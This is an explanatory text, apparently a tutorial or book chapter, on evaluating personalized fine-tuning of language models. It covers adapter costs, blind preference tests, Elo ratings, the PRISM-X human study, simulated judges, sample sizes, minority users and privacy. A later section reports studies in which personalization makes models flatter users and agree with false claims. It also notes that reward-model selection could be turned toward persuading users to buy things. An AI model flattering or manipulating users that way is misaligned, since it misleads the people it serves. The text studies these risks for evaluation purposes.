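If a developer fine-tunes all of Llama-3.2-3B for each user, they must store about three billion numbers per user. At two bytes per number, that is 6 gigabytes per user, or 6 petabytes for a million users. For a table of 3,072 by 3,072 numbers in the original model, LoRA at the size that Thonet and colleagues used (rank 32) stores only 2 × 32 × 3,072 extra numbers, about 2% as many. The full set of extra numbers, called an adapter, takes roughly 20 to 100 megabytes, depending on how many parts of the model it covers. A server can keep one copy of the original model in memory and load each user's adapter when that user arrives.

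The following table gives rough costs for a questionnaire the size of ELIP:

| Method | Stored for each user | Work once per user | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All picks in the prompt | About 2,000 words | None | Reading about 2,000 words |
| Inferred description | A paragraph | Writing the description | Reading a paragraph |
| Best of 10 with FaRM | 20 weights | Fitting the weights | 9 more responses and 200 feature scores |
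| Drift | 7 weights | Adding up scores | 8 runs of a small model per token |
| DPO with an adapter | 20–100 MB | Training on 150 pairs | Almost none |
| FaST with online DPO and an adapter | 20–100 MB | 500 responses, 10,000 feature scores and training | Almost none |
| FaST with RFT and an adapter | 20–100 MB | 2,500 responses, 50,000 feature scores and training | Almost none |
| FaST with RFT and a full model | About 6 GB | The same | None |

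The training is short, and most of FaST's work goes into writing and scoring responses. Best-of-N does the same kind of work each time the user asks a question. FaST with RFT requires less of this work in total than best-of-10 after about 250 to 280 questions, and FaST with online DPO requires less after 50 to 60. For someone who asks only three questions, a prompt is clearly the better choice.

An adapter also works only with the model it was trained on. When the developer switches to a new model, they have to retrain every user's adapter, but they can still use the descriptions and FaRM weights. The developer should therefore keep each user's original picks after fine-tuning, with the user's permission.

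## Testing whether the user is better served

After fine-tuning, the developer has a model that writes differently for each user, but different isn't necessarily better. Four tests can show whether a user has gained anything, all on contexts that played no part in the fitting:

1. Predict which options the user picks on held-out contexts from the questionnaire.
2. Show the user two new responses to the same question, one from the personalized model and one from the unpersonalized model, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer.
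3. Do the same with a model fitted to another user in place of the unpersonalized one.
4. Give the personalized and unpersonalized models questions with known answers and count the mistakes.

The first test takes almost no extra work, because the developer already has the picks. It shows whether the reward model has learned preferences that carry over to new questions, but not whether the language model can write text that fits them. On ELIP, FaRM predicted picks about 4 points better than the conventional reward model that Thonet and colleagues used for generation, but the texts produced using the two reward models were about equally good.

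The second test comes closest to what the developer wants to know. Pădurean and colleagues tested UserAlign on 960 people in a similar way. However, if the personalized model wins, the developer can't tell whether it suits this user or simply writes better for everyone.

The third test separates these explanations. Suppose users prefer their own model to the unpersonalized one 65% of the time, and a stranger's model to the unpersonalized one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would then prefer their own model to the stranger's only 55% of the time, so most of the improvement would not come from matching their personal taste.

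The third test can mislead on its own, because a stranger's model may lose by being bad for this user. In the personality study by Zhu and colleagues, the assistant matched to a person did much better than its opposite but hardly better than the original model. The developer therefore needs both results:

| Beats the unpersonalized model? | Beats another user's model? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
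| Yes | Yes | The model has learned something personal that helps |
| Yes | No | The model has improved for everybody |
| No | Yes | The model has learned the user's taste, but the user gains nothing from it |
| No | No | The model has learned nothing useful |

The other user should be chosen at random. On ELIP, a random other user differs from AAA on an average of 1.7 of the three dimensions, while BBB differs on all three and would make the personalized model look better than it is. A developer with a pilot group can also compare the personalized model with one tuned on everyone's pooled picks. The pooled model is harder to beat, and the comparison matters commercially because one model for everybody is much cheaper to run.

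The fourth test is necessary because users can't always tell when personalization has made answers less accurate. A child who enjoys a joke about bridges may not notice that the explanation around it is wrong. Suppose both models answer the same 400 factual questions, and the unpersonalized model gets 320 right while the personalized one gets 308. If the results are treated as two separate samples, the 3-point drop is only about one standard error. Looking at the questions where only one model is right makes the test far more sensitive. If there are 28 such questions, and the unpersonalized model is right on 20 and the personalized model on 8, a split that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time.

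### An audit of FaST's evaluation

Thonet and colleagues ran the first two tests, with language models in place of the user. This is how the work was divided on ELIP:

| Step | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing the questions | The researchers |
| Defining the eight users | The researchers, with dimensions from Personalized Soups |
| Writing the options | GPT-4o |
| Picking an option for each user | GPT-4o, after reading the user's profile |
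| Proposing the features | GPT-4o |
| Scoring the features | Phi-4-Mini |
| Writing the new responses | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Judging the new responses | GPT-4o-mini, after reading the same profile |

The evaluation uses no human preferences. It shows that FaST can recover a hidden profile from picks and produce text that another language model judges to fit it. That is a real achievement, since FaST never sees the profile. But if GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both favor text that people don't find funny, FaST could learn to produce it and score well without amusing people.

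The judge's scores for ELIP also measure something narrower than the quality of an answer. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives a 5 if a response satisfies all three of the user's preferences, a 4 for two and a 3 for one, as long as it contradicts none. A response that contradicts one gets a 2. An explanation for AAA that is simple and funny but too long therefore scores lower than one that is only simple, though a real reader might well prefer the first. The instructions don't tell the judge to check whether the explanation is true, so a false answer can score 5.

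On ELIP, the unpersonalized Llama model averaged 2.69 and even GPT-4o, given the profile, averaged only 3.49, so the practical range was about 0.8 points. FaST with RFT scored 0.57 points above the Llama model, which is more impressive than the same gain would be if scores near 5 were common.

Fitting and testing overlapped in two small ways, neither of which seems serious. GPT-4o proposed the features from the training contexts of one random division of the data, and Thonet and colleagues reused those features for the other divisions. About half of the test contexts in those other divisions had therefore been in GPT-4o's input, but that input included no picks. The main results also average over validation and test contexts, although the validation contexts had helped to select the reward model. FaST with RFT scored 3.25 on ELIP's validation contexts and 3.27 on its test contexts, so including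 the validation contexts did not inflate the average.

Thonet and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on language models as judges, but they give several reasons to trust the results. They had the judges score responses and also compare them directly with a weak baseline (the unpersonalized model) and a strong one (the option the simulated user had picked). They cite earlier work in which scores from similar instructions agreed closely with human judgments. They also checked that the average scores came out in the expected order, with the unpersonalized responses lowest, the picked options higher and GPT-4o's custom responses highest.

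This check would have detected a judge that ignored the profile, but it can't detect one whose ratings differ from people's, because GPT-4o had used the same profiles to make the picks and write the custom responses. Using several measures doesn't solve this, since GPT-4o-mini supplies all of them. The user study that Thonet and colleagues suggest for future work would help. Participants would answer ELIP's training and validation questions themselves and then rate personalized responses to the test questions.

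### When Elo and win rates disagree

Thonet and colleagues say that their measures generally show the same trends, but DPO's results on DnD are one large exception. DPO beat the unpersonalized model in about 75% of comparisons there, yet it came 14th of 15 in the Elo ranking.

Elo ratings come from chess. Every method starts at 1500 points, and the expected win rate against an opponent is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)).

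The Elo model is the Bradley-Terry model with the scores in different units. After each comparison, a method's rating changes by 16 × (result − expected win rate), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. When two methods rated 1500 are compared, the winner's rating rises to 1508 and the loser's falls to 1492. The order of the comparisons affects the final ratings, so Thonet and colleagues averaged the ratings over 25 random orders.

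The formula also works backwards. From two final ratings, it gives the win rate that one method should have against the other, which can be checked against the win rate in direct comparisons. Here is that check for five methods on DnD:

| Method | Against unpersonalized, direct | Against unpersonalized, from Elo | Against user's pick, direct | Against user's pick, from Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
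| FaST with online DPO | 82% | 91% | 62% | 67% |
| FaST with RFT | 81% | 89% | 59% | 59% |
| Inferred description | 79% | 83% | 54% | 48% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% | 72% | 43% | 33% |
| DPO | 75% | 61% | 47% | 23% |

In direct comparisons, DPO's actions were nearly as good as the ones the characters had picked, but its rating implies that it would lose three out of four of these comparisons.

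The conflict may be due to chance, since each pair of methods met only 50 times in a tournament, in five random situations for each of the ten characters. But Thonet and colleagues ran three tournaments, mostly with different situations, and the results correlated above 0.9. DPO's actions may also hold up against these two opponents but lose badly to those of most other methods, a pattern that a single rating can't represent. Or there could be a mistake, such as a different version of the DPO model in the tournament. The paper doesn't discuss the conflict. DPO's average score on DnD puts it near the middle of the 15 methods, so the Elo ranking is probably the less reliable result.

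A developer usually only needs to decide whether to replace the current model, and can do so by comparing it directly with the candidate. An Elo rating also includes results against methods that nobody plans to use. Elo is more useful for narrowing down a long list of candidates, but even then it's worth checking whether the ratings reproduce the direct win rates.

### A test with 530 real people

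The PRISM-X experiment by Kirk and colleagues had what FaST's evaluation lacked. In September 2025, it brought back 530 of the 1,500 people who had rated responses from 21 language models in 2023 for the original PRISM dataset. They were born in 52 countries and lived in 32, though almost half lived in the United Kingdom or the United States, and about 60% had a university degree. The session took 52 minutes on average and paid £12 an hour.

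Each participant talked to the four models described in the previous section: ordinary, prompted, fine-tuned on pooled ratings, and fine-tuned with a personal component. There were four conversations, one on any topic, one on the participant's values, one on a controversial subject and one on their emotional wellbeing. In each, the participant typed a message, saw all four replies side by side, and chose the one they liked most and the one that felt most personalized. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them on both criteria and rated them from 0 to 100. Finally, they stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each model, although they did not actually pay.

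| Model | Chosen as best first reply | Odds of being liked most, relative to ordinary | Odds of feeling most personalized, relative to ordinary | Rating, relative to ordinary | Weekly price, relative to ordinary | Length of first reply (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized fine-tuning | 31.8% | 1.46 | 1.62 | +5.8 | +$0.43 | 355 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | 1.31 | 1.51 | +4.3 | +$0.33 | 355 |
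| Ordinary | 22.0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | $0 | 306 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 | 262 |

Under the choice model, the odds ratios imply that people would prefer the personalized model's first reply to the ordinary model's 59% of the time, but to the pooled model's only 53% of the time. The lead over the pooled model was borderline statistically significant. After the full conversations, the personalized and pooled models did not differ significantly in their chances of being ranked first, but the personalized model scored a statistically significant 1.5 points higher on a scale from 0 to 100.

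About 7% of conversations had a technical error, and the pooled model failed most often. Without a correction for these errors, the personalized model's lead over the pooled model on the first reply looks about twice as large. Studies in which people compare models should record technical failures separately, because otherwise server errors will count against the model.

Participants picked the same reply as the most personalized and as their favorite 79% of the time. The pooled model, which did not distinguish between participants, came close to the personalized model on how personalized its replies felt, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Asking users whether a response feels personal is therefore a poor way to find out whether it is personalized.

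Length explains a good part of the results. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. If length itself caused this, the fine-tuned models' 49 extra characters would multiply their odds by about 1.25, enough to account for most of the pooled model's advantage and over half of the personalized model's. The prompted model's replies were 44 characters shorter than the ordinary model's, which would multiply its odds by 0.82, almost exactly the change observed. When Kirk and colleagues controlled for length, the personalized model kept a significant advantage over the ordinary one, while the pooled model lost much of its lead.

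People also gave higher ratings to more flattering conversations of the same length, so a blind preference can reward flattery that doesn't serve the user. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score each conversation for flattery on a ten-point scale, and each extra point went with a rating about 2 points higher. More reassuringly, the strongest predictor was concrete, specific content, with each extra point on its scale going with a rating nearly 5 points higher.

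The personal component may have added so little because each participant had rated only a few conversations. The two years between the ratings and the test don't obviously explain it, since 92% of participants agreed, when shown the description of an ideal AI they had written in 2023, that it still represented their preferences.

### Simulated copies of the same people

Kirk and colleagues also ran the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. Its instructions included the person's demographic details, their description of an ideal AI and an account of their values. In the easier version, GPT-4o read the participant's four real conversations and ranked them. In the harder version, it held its own conversations with the four models first.

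The harder version ranked the four models in the same order as the people did. The easier version swapped only the top two, the personalized and pooled models, which were close, but that comparison mattered most for personalization. Both versions' estimates of the models' strengths correlated with the human ones at 0.98 or higher, which is less impressive than it sounds because there were only four models.

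For individual people, the simulations were much worse:

| | Same favorite model as the participant | Same order for a pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 50% |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-4o reading the real conversations | 40% | 61% |
| The participant's own ratings | 69% | 79% |

The last column follows from the rank correlations that Kirk and colleagues report. The bottom row compares each person's ratings with the ranking they gave in the same session. People aren't perfectly consistent, so we can't expect any simulation to reach 100%.

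Some of the errors were systematic. After its own conversations, GPT-4o ranked the model in the first position best 45% of the time and the one in the last position only 7%. People had only a slight preference for the last position, which they ranked best 29% of the time. Randomizing the order, as Thonet and colleagues did, keeps this bias from favoring one method, but it also makes real differences look smaller. If a judge picks the first of two responses regardless of content in 30% of cases, a method whose responses are better 70% of the time will win only 64%.

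The simulated users also favored safe subjects such as remote work and universal basic income, while only real people brought up abortion or the latest news. GPT-4o's messages were much more flattering than people's, averaging 3.4 against 1.2 on a ten-point scale, and the models behaved differently in response. A developer who tests on invented conversations is therefore also testing on questions that differ from those real users ask.

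These results apply to GPT-4o with a written profile, and Kirk and colleagues point to newer simulators trained on real behavior that may do better. FaST's evaluation also differs because an ELIP user's profile describes that user completely. AAA is defined entirely by three lines of text, so there are no hidden preferences for GPT-4o-mini to misjudge. The 61% result shows what may happen when the same kind of judge stands in for a person whose profile leaves most things out.

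### Can a reward model or judge replace the user?

A judge can go wrong because it lacks information about what the user wants, or because it can't identify which response meets those wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on which problem is worse. The benchmark uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society from an existing dataset, each from a different user. For every question, the dataset lists around five points that the user wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a model from Google, wrote one response that addressed those points and another that avoided them. A reward model passes if it scores the first response higher.

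For example, one user's list for a question about a problem at work includes communication with their supervisor. The preferred response encourages them to have a structured conversation, while the other gives only technical advice. The differences are thus mostly in content, whereas ELIP's are mostly in style.

Five people divided the responses among themselves and rated each one from 1 to 5, and a sixth person checked the results. Responses with problems went back for rewriting, in two rounds. The table shows the range of average final ratings across the three subject areas:

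| | Preferred responses | Rejected responses |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
| Covers the user's points | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The rejected responses are 0.3 to 0.7 points worse on every measure of general quality, so Ma and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the responses differ only in how well they suit the user. The raters also worked from the lists and weren't the people who had asked the questions.

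No reward model or general-purpose language model exceeded 76% accuracy in any of the three subject areas; guessing would give 50%. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 72% to 76%, perhaps partly because it had written the responses. GPT-5.1 scored 65% to 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 67% to 74%. Larger models didn't reliably do better. In one family, the reward model with 7 billion parameters beat the one with 20 billion in all three areas.

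The models had no information about the user in the main test, so these scores measure how well a judge can do using general taste alone. They aren't evidence that the models are bad at personalization. Ma and colleagues explain that some points on the lists are things almost anyone would want, such as good advice about talking to a supervisor. Writing style may also help, since a simple program that used only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time, as often as some of the reward models.

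When the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also given the user's list of points, it was right 98% to 99% of the time. So it could identify a suitable response when it had the list, and the hard part was working out what belonged on it. Giving standard reward models ten items from the user's history lowered their accuracy. Using a separate model to first turn the history into a list of likely points prevented most of that loss and often produced a small gain.

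FaST's judge has the complete profile, which makes grading easier. A developer with real users has only their picks. If a language model infers a description from those picks and a judge grades with it, a mistake in the description will affect both the responses and their grades, and the developer won't notice.

High agreement between a model judge and people on easy pairs is also weak evidence that they would agree on close ones. Ma and colleagues had a language model score the responses using the lists, and it agreed with the human raters about which was better in 97.5% of pairs, but the two responses in each pair were opposites by design. A personalized response and an ordinary one may be much more alike.

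Accuracy on such a test may not predict which reward model produces the best text. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose the best of 16 responses from a small language model. The responses chosen with the least accurate reward model ranked second in quality. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the chosen text was 0.26, rising to 0.37 when they instead trained the language model with each reward model. They present these results as strong evidence for the benchmark because two older benchmarks had lower correlations, but with only six models, correlations this small could easily be due to chance.

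A reward model is especially unreliable as a judge of text it helped produce. FaST trains the language model on the responses FaRM ranks highest, so a rising FaRM score is evidence only that the training ran. Model judges are still useful for discarding weak versions before people see them. A developer can check a judge by giving it the user's training picks, asking it to predict the held-out picks, and comparing its accuracy with FaRM's.

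### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose the developer wants to know whether users prefer their own model to another user's. In the earlier example, they did so 55% of the time. To tell 55% from 50%, the usual formula for the number of comparisons is

n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 783.

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when users have no preference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 55%. With 783 comparisons, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the developer would need a win rate above about 53.5% to conclude that users have a preference. With 100 comparisons, the standard error is 5 points, so a result of 55% would be only one standard error above 50% and weak evidence of a preference.

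The formula assumes that every comparison is independent, as if each came from a different person. Asking the same person again adds less information, because someone whom the model suits will keep preferring it. If each person makes m comparisons, the developer has to multiply the total by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where ρ measures how alike one person's answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (always the same). In PRISM-X, ρ was about 0.06 for whether a participant chose the prompted model's first reply. With that value, the requirements are:

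| Comparisons per person | People | Comparisons in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 783 | 783 |
| 5 | 195 | 975 |
| 10 | 121 | 1,210 |
| 25 | 77 | 1,925 |
| 50 | 62 | 3,100 |

Twenty-five comparisons per person is a reasonable choice. If the responses are about 30 words long, like those on civil engineering, each participant reads about 1,500 words in six minutes or so. Going from 25 to 50 comparisons doubles each participant's work and reduces the number of participants needed by only 15. However, ρ could well be higher for personalized models, because they may suit some people far better than others. At ρ = 0.2, the developer would need 182 people with 25 comparisons each. A pilot can estimate ρ.

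Smaller effects take many more comparisons to detect. The personalized model in PRISM-X would beat the pooled one about 53% of the time, and detecting a lead of that size takes about 2,500 independent comparisons, or roughly 240 people with 25 each. Few evaluations of personalization are that large. The test of PReF, with 28 volunteers and 15 comparisons each, was large enough to detect a 67% win rate over GPT-4o's ordinary responses, but would have been too small to detect a 53% win rate over a pooled model.

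Simulated judges don't remove the need for large samples. Suppose a judge agrees with the user on 61% of pairs, like GPT-4o reading the real conversations, and that its mistakes don't favor either model. If users truly prefer the personalized model 60% of the time, the judge will prefer it

0.61 × 0.60 + 0.39 × 0.40 = 52%

of the time. The developer would need about 4,000 of the judge's comparisons to detect this, against about 200 from users. The judge's comparisons may still be cheaper, but if its mistakes do favor one model, because it likes longer answers, for instance, no number of them will correct the result.

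A test on a single user can detect only a large effect. Someone who makes 25 comparisons has to choose the personalized model at least 18 times before the result is unlikely to be due to chance, and they have a good chance of reaching 18 only if they prefer it nearly 80% of the time. A test with 77 people can show that personalization helps on average while leaving the developer unsure, for almost every one of them, whether it helps.

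## Checking for poor fit, privacy loss and manipulation

Personalization can serve some users badly even when it helps on average. For example, a questionnaire may suit 90 people out of 100 and offer the other ten nothing they like. Users may also miss some harms when they compare responses, because they can prefer a model that flatters them and can't see what happens to their questionnaire answers.

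### When no option fits

Grog, the barbarian in DnD, is the clearest case of poor fit in Thonet et al. His own picks suited him worse than average, scoring 2.87 out of 5, while the new actions generated with FaST scored 3.30. For example, none of the three options at the sorcerer's tower was an attack, but the model trained with FaST had him draw his sword and charge. GPT-4o-mini rated the new actions above his own picks in 70.7% of comparisons, compared with an average of 58.9% across all ten characters.

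FaST can favor actions more extreme than the options offered because FaRM learns a direction of preference. Suppose the three actions at the tower score 1, 2 and 3 for direct action, and Grog picks the 3. His weight for direct action is 0.26, so a new action that scores 5 gets 0.26 × 2 = 0.52 more points than his pick if the other features stay the same.

The same straight line can also overshoot what a user likes. Someone who likes mild jokes but hates slapstick will pick the funniest option as long as none scores above 3 for humor. A user who wants as many jokes as possible would give the same answers, so FaST would push the model toward slapstick for both. To tell them apart, a developer needs some options that are more extreme than most users will like.

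A result from one simulated character is weak evidence that FaST helps people with unusual tastes. Thonet and colleagues singled out Grog from ten characters, and they don't report how the unpersonalized Llama model did for him. That model's average over all characters was 3.09, higher than the score of the options Grog picked, so part of his improvement may come from replacing GPT-4o's tame options. Grog's taste is also easy to satisfy, since any language model can write about charging at a tower, but a user who wants expert jokes about engineering may be much harder to please.

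A "none of these" answer would help the developer find users like Grog. In the choice model, it can be an extra option with a fixed score, such as 0. The three options in the running example score 1.7, −0.2 and 0.9, so the user would choose "none of these" with a probability of

1 / (1 + 5.47 + 0.82 + 2.46) = 0.10.

If another user likes every option 3 points less, the probability rises to 0.70. Without the extra answer, the two users would be indistinguishable.

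A "none of these" option can reveal poor fit, but some people are fussier than others, so the developer has to fit its score separately for each user. A tired user may also click it to avoid reading. It is better to ask the user to pick the best option and then ask whether they would want to receive it. This still reveals poor fit, and the developer also learns which option the user prefers. If a user rejects most of their picks, the developer shouldn't rely on that user's weights. If many users reject their picks on the same question, the developer should rewrite that question.

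### Users with uncommon tastes

FaRM fits Grog's weights without using any other character's picks, so the majority's taste can't override his. Pooling people's answers removes this protection. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse pooled reward models predict the choices of people with uncommon preferences.

They calculated a support rate for each user, which is roughly the share of other users with the same preferences. Their first test used 100 simulated users from PersonalLLM, and the 15 with the lowest support rates formed the minority. The second used DSP, a dataset in which each response comes in several styles. Of its 500 simulated users, 60% preferred an academic style and 25% a business style. The remaining 15%, split evenly among three other styles, formed the minority.

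PAFO trains a reward model in three stages:

1. It trains a personalized reward model on everyone's choices. This model mostly learns the majority's tastes.
2. It makes a copy for each minority group and trains the copy further on that group's choices alone.
3. It trains a single final model to reproduce, for each pair of responses, the score gap given by the model for that user's group. The final model also learns from the users' actual choices.

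The developer needs to know who belongs to which group during training, but not afterwards. The table shows how often each model predicted a user's choice between two responses:

| Model | PersonalLLM, minority | PersonalLLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model for everybody | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Personalized model from stage 1 | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
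| The same, with more weight on minority choices | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority model from stage 2 | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

GPO's personalized predictions were wrong about the minority two thirds of the time. Guessing would have been wrong only half the time, so GPO was predicting the majority's preferences for people who wanted something else.

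Most of PAFO's improvement over GPO was already present in the personalized model from stage 1. On PersonalLLM, the 15 minority users had 20 test pairs each, so PAFO's gain of 4.7 points over that model amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 300. The gain on DSP is more convincing because it was measured on about 1,500 pairs. Zhao and colleagues used only simulated users and acknowledge that they did no human audit.

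A developer can use the support rate without training PAFO. On a fixed questionnaire, the developer can calculate it by finding the share of other users who made each of a user's picks, then averaging those shares. The developer can then check whether accuracy on held-out questions is lower for users with lower support rates. For the single reward model on PersonalLLM, a support rate 10 points lower went with accuracy about 8 points lower. PAFO reduced that accuracy gap to 4 points.

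### What the answers reveal

The developer has to collect people's answers to calculate support rates, and a few dozen answers can be quite revealing. Someone who always chooses the child-friendly explanation may be a child, or an adult who reads with difficulty. A questionnaire like DnD, with its choices between attacking, negotiating and hiding, could reveal a person's attitude to risk and rules.

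Removing names from the answers doesn't make them anonymous. Even if two people both had exactly the same taste as the user in the running example, the chance that they would give identical answers to 50 such questions is less than one in a trillion. If a company shares its answer sheets without names, anyone who has a copy with names can match the two and identify the people who answered.

A person who fills in the questionnaire again is much harder to recognize. The user in the example would repeat about 24 of the 50 answers, while someone clicking at random would match about 17. Among a million random clickers, roughly 20,000 would match at least 24 answers.

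Cai and colleagues warn that a model trained on people's feedback may memorize private information and reveal it in its responses, even if the developer has removed the user IDs. Thonet and colleagues suggest avoiding this by training one model per user on the user's device, so that the answers never leave the device. Much of FaST suits this arrangement, since the developer can send the questionnaire's feature scores to every device, and fitting the weights there is quick.

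The tuning is harder because FaST with RFT generates and scores thousands of responses for each user. Thonet and colleagues did all their tuning on A100 graphics processors. They suggest that LoRA could make tuning possible on users' devices, but they didn't test this. DPO with LoRA would need less computation, since it doesn't require new responses.

On-device training protects the answers from a leak or misuse at the company, but not from someone who gets hold of the device. That person could also learn something about the user's taste from the adapter. The protection also ends if the device sends the adapter or the weights to a server that writes the responses, because even 20 weights are a fairly complete summary of what the questionnaire revealed.

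If all answers stay on users' devices, the developer can't learn a reward basis from them, give newcomers a better starting point or notice that a group is badly served. A reasonable compromise is to ask a pilot group for permission to pool their answers. The developer learns the shared functions or average weights from those answers and sends them to everyone else's device, where the program fits the personal part. This works less well if people who agree to share their answers have different tastes from those who refuse.

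### Flattery, persuasion and narrower views

Keeping the answers private doesn't stop the model from using them badly. The most direct evidence concerns flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to draw unwarranted agreement from a model, such as approval of a false claim. They attributed each message to one of 953 invented people, then gave the messages to 14 language models with or without a one-paragraph profile of the person.

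Giving the models the user's own profile raised their rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test, not an estimate of how often models agree inappropriately in practice.

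*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. When models received a summary of a user's conversations, the rate of overly agreeable personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change, so the problem isn't inevitable.

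A model can take a warmer tone without deferring to the user. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personalized responses generally contained more emotional support and hedging. But the models didn't systematically change whom they blamed in moral disputes, and in open-ended advice they accepted the user's view of the problem less often.

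All three experiments put information about the user in the prompt, whereas FaST trains the model. Another experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues is closer to FaST because it also trained the model, a Llama of the same size. They used reinforcement learning, with a language model grading the responses for a quality such as supportiveness or empathy. For each of 20 qualities, they trained one version to show more of it and another to show its opposite. On average, the versions trained to show more of a quality agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained to show its opposite. For supportiveness, the gap was 6 percentage points.

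These 20 qualities were selected because they seemed likely to encourage flattery, and 20 randomly chosen ones had no consistent effect. Still, the result shows that rewarding a harmless-sounding quality can also reward agreement with the user. ELIP's features include emotional engagement, so a developer should check for this effect before using FaST. The factual accuracy test in the previous section can include questions in which the user states a mistaken belief, and the developer can count how often each model corrects it.

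The evidence that personalization makes models more persuasive is mixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had language models argue with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom about political issues. Talking to a model given the simplest prompt moved people's opinions by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. Personalization added 0.43 points on average, and none of the three methods tested added more than 1 point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points, although changes that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

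*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a much larger effect from a 2025 study by Salvi and colleagues, in which personalization raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) appears to describe the same experiment, which it presents as a comparison between human debaters and GPT-4 with demographic information. If so, the 81.2% figure includes any advantage GPT-4 would have over human debaters even without personalization.

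Poor fit can weaken persuasion. In two experiments on charity appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones. Correctly tailored messages beat generic ones in only one of the experiments.

These studies mostly used demographic details and opinions, which a questionnaire about tone doesn't collect. But the personalization method would be easy to misuse. Hackenburg and colleagues used a reward model to select the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies, which is best-of-N sampling with a different goal. A company that already personalizes responses this way could select the replies most likely to make users buy something instead of the ones they're most likely to prefer.

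A model could also narrow a user's views without trying to persuade them of anything. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) argues that a model that adapts to one person could form an echo chamber around them. This might happen with "evolutionary perspective", one of ELIP's 20 features. A user who rejects evolution would tend to avoid options that mention it, which would give the feature a negative weight for that user. FaST would then train the model to leave evolution out of its explanations of biology.

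*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that such risks are manageable if developers personalize only within limits that apply to everybody. A fixed questionnaire makes this fairly easy because the developer can write options that contain the same facts and differ only in style, and can delete features such as evolutionary perspective before fitting any weights.

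### Letting users switch features off

Thonet and colleagues propose a further safeguard, which they didn't test. Because FaRM's features have names, a company can tell users which ones influence the assistant and let them switch off any they don't want. A simple switch might not work, for several reasons.

Suppose that user AAA switches off humor, and the program sets that weight to zero. A playful explanation might score 4 points higher than a plain one on humor and 2 points higher on visual imagery, emotional engagement and metaphor. With AAA's weights, its lead in total score is

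0.41 × 4 + 0.40 × 2 + 0.32 × 2 + 0.31 × 2 = 3.70

with humor and 2.06 without it. FaRM would still predict that AAA prefers the playful explanation 89% of the time.

Refitting the other weights without a feature is normally a safer way to remove it than setting its weight to zero, but it can leave more of the unwanted preference in place. Suppose a list contains both "humor" and "playfulness", every option scores the same on both, and each has a weight of 0.25. Setting humor's weight to zero halves the preference, but refitting raises playfulness's weight to about 0.5, which restores the full preference.

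A better method is to subtract from each of the other features the part that humor predicts. If imagery, engagement and metaphor each tend to rise by half a point for every point of humor, the program can subtract that amount from each of them. In the example, this removes the playful explanation's whole lead. AAA's liking for imagery would still count when one explanation is more vivid than another but no funnier.

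The developer also has to know what the user means by switching humor off. With a weight of zero, FaRM doesn't take humor into account, so the model may still joke as often as it did before personalization. A user who wants no jokes at all needs a negative weight.

Changing FaRM doesn't change a language model that FaST has already tuned. With best-of-N sampling, new weights take effect at the next question, but with FaST the developer has to tune the model again. The developer should start from the original version, because the tuned one writes mostly funny responses and a reward model that ignores humor won't score a response higher for being serious. The developer should also leave AAA's own picks out of the first round, because they are often funny.

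Users also need to understand what they are switching off, and a feature's name can mislead them, as with Grog's positive weight for "risk assessment". Two sample responses, one scoring high and one scoring low, would explain a feature better than its name. Users can only switch off listed features, and ELIP's list has none for agreeing with the user, so a model could become more flattering without any change in the settings the user sees.

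A developer can check whether a switch works by having the retuned model answer held-out questions and scoring the answers for humor. If the answers are still funnier than the unpersonalized model's, the preference is affecting them in some other way.
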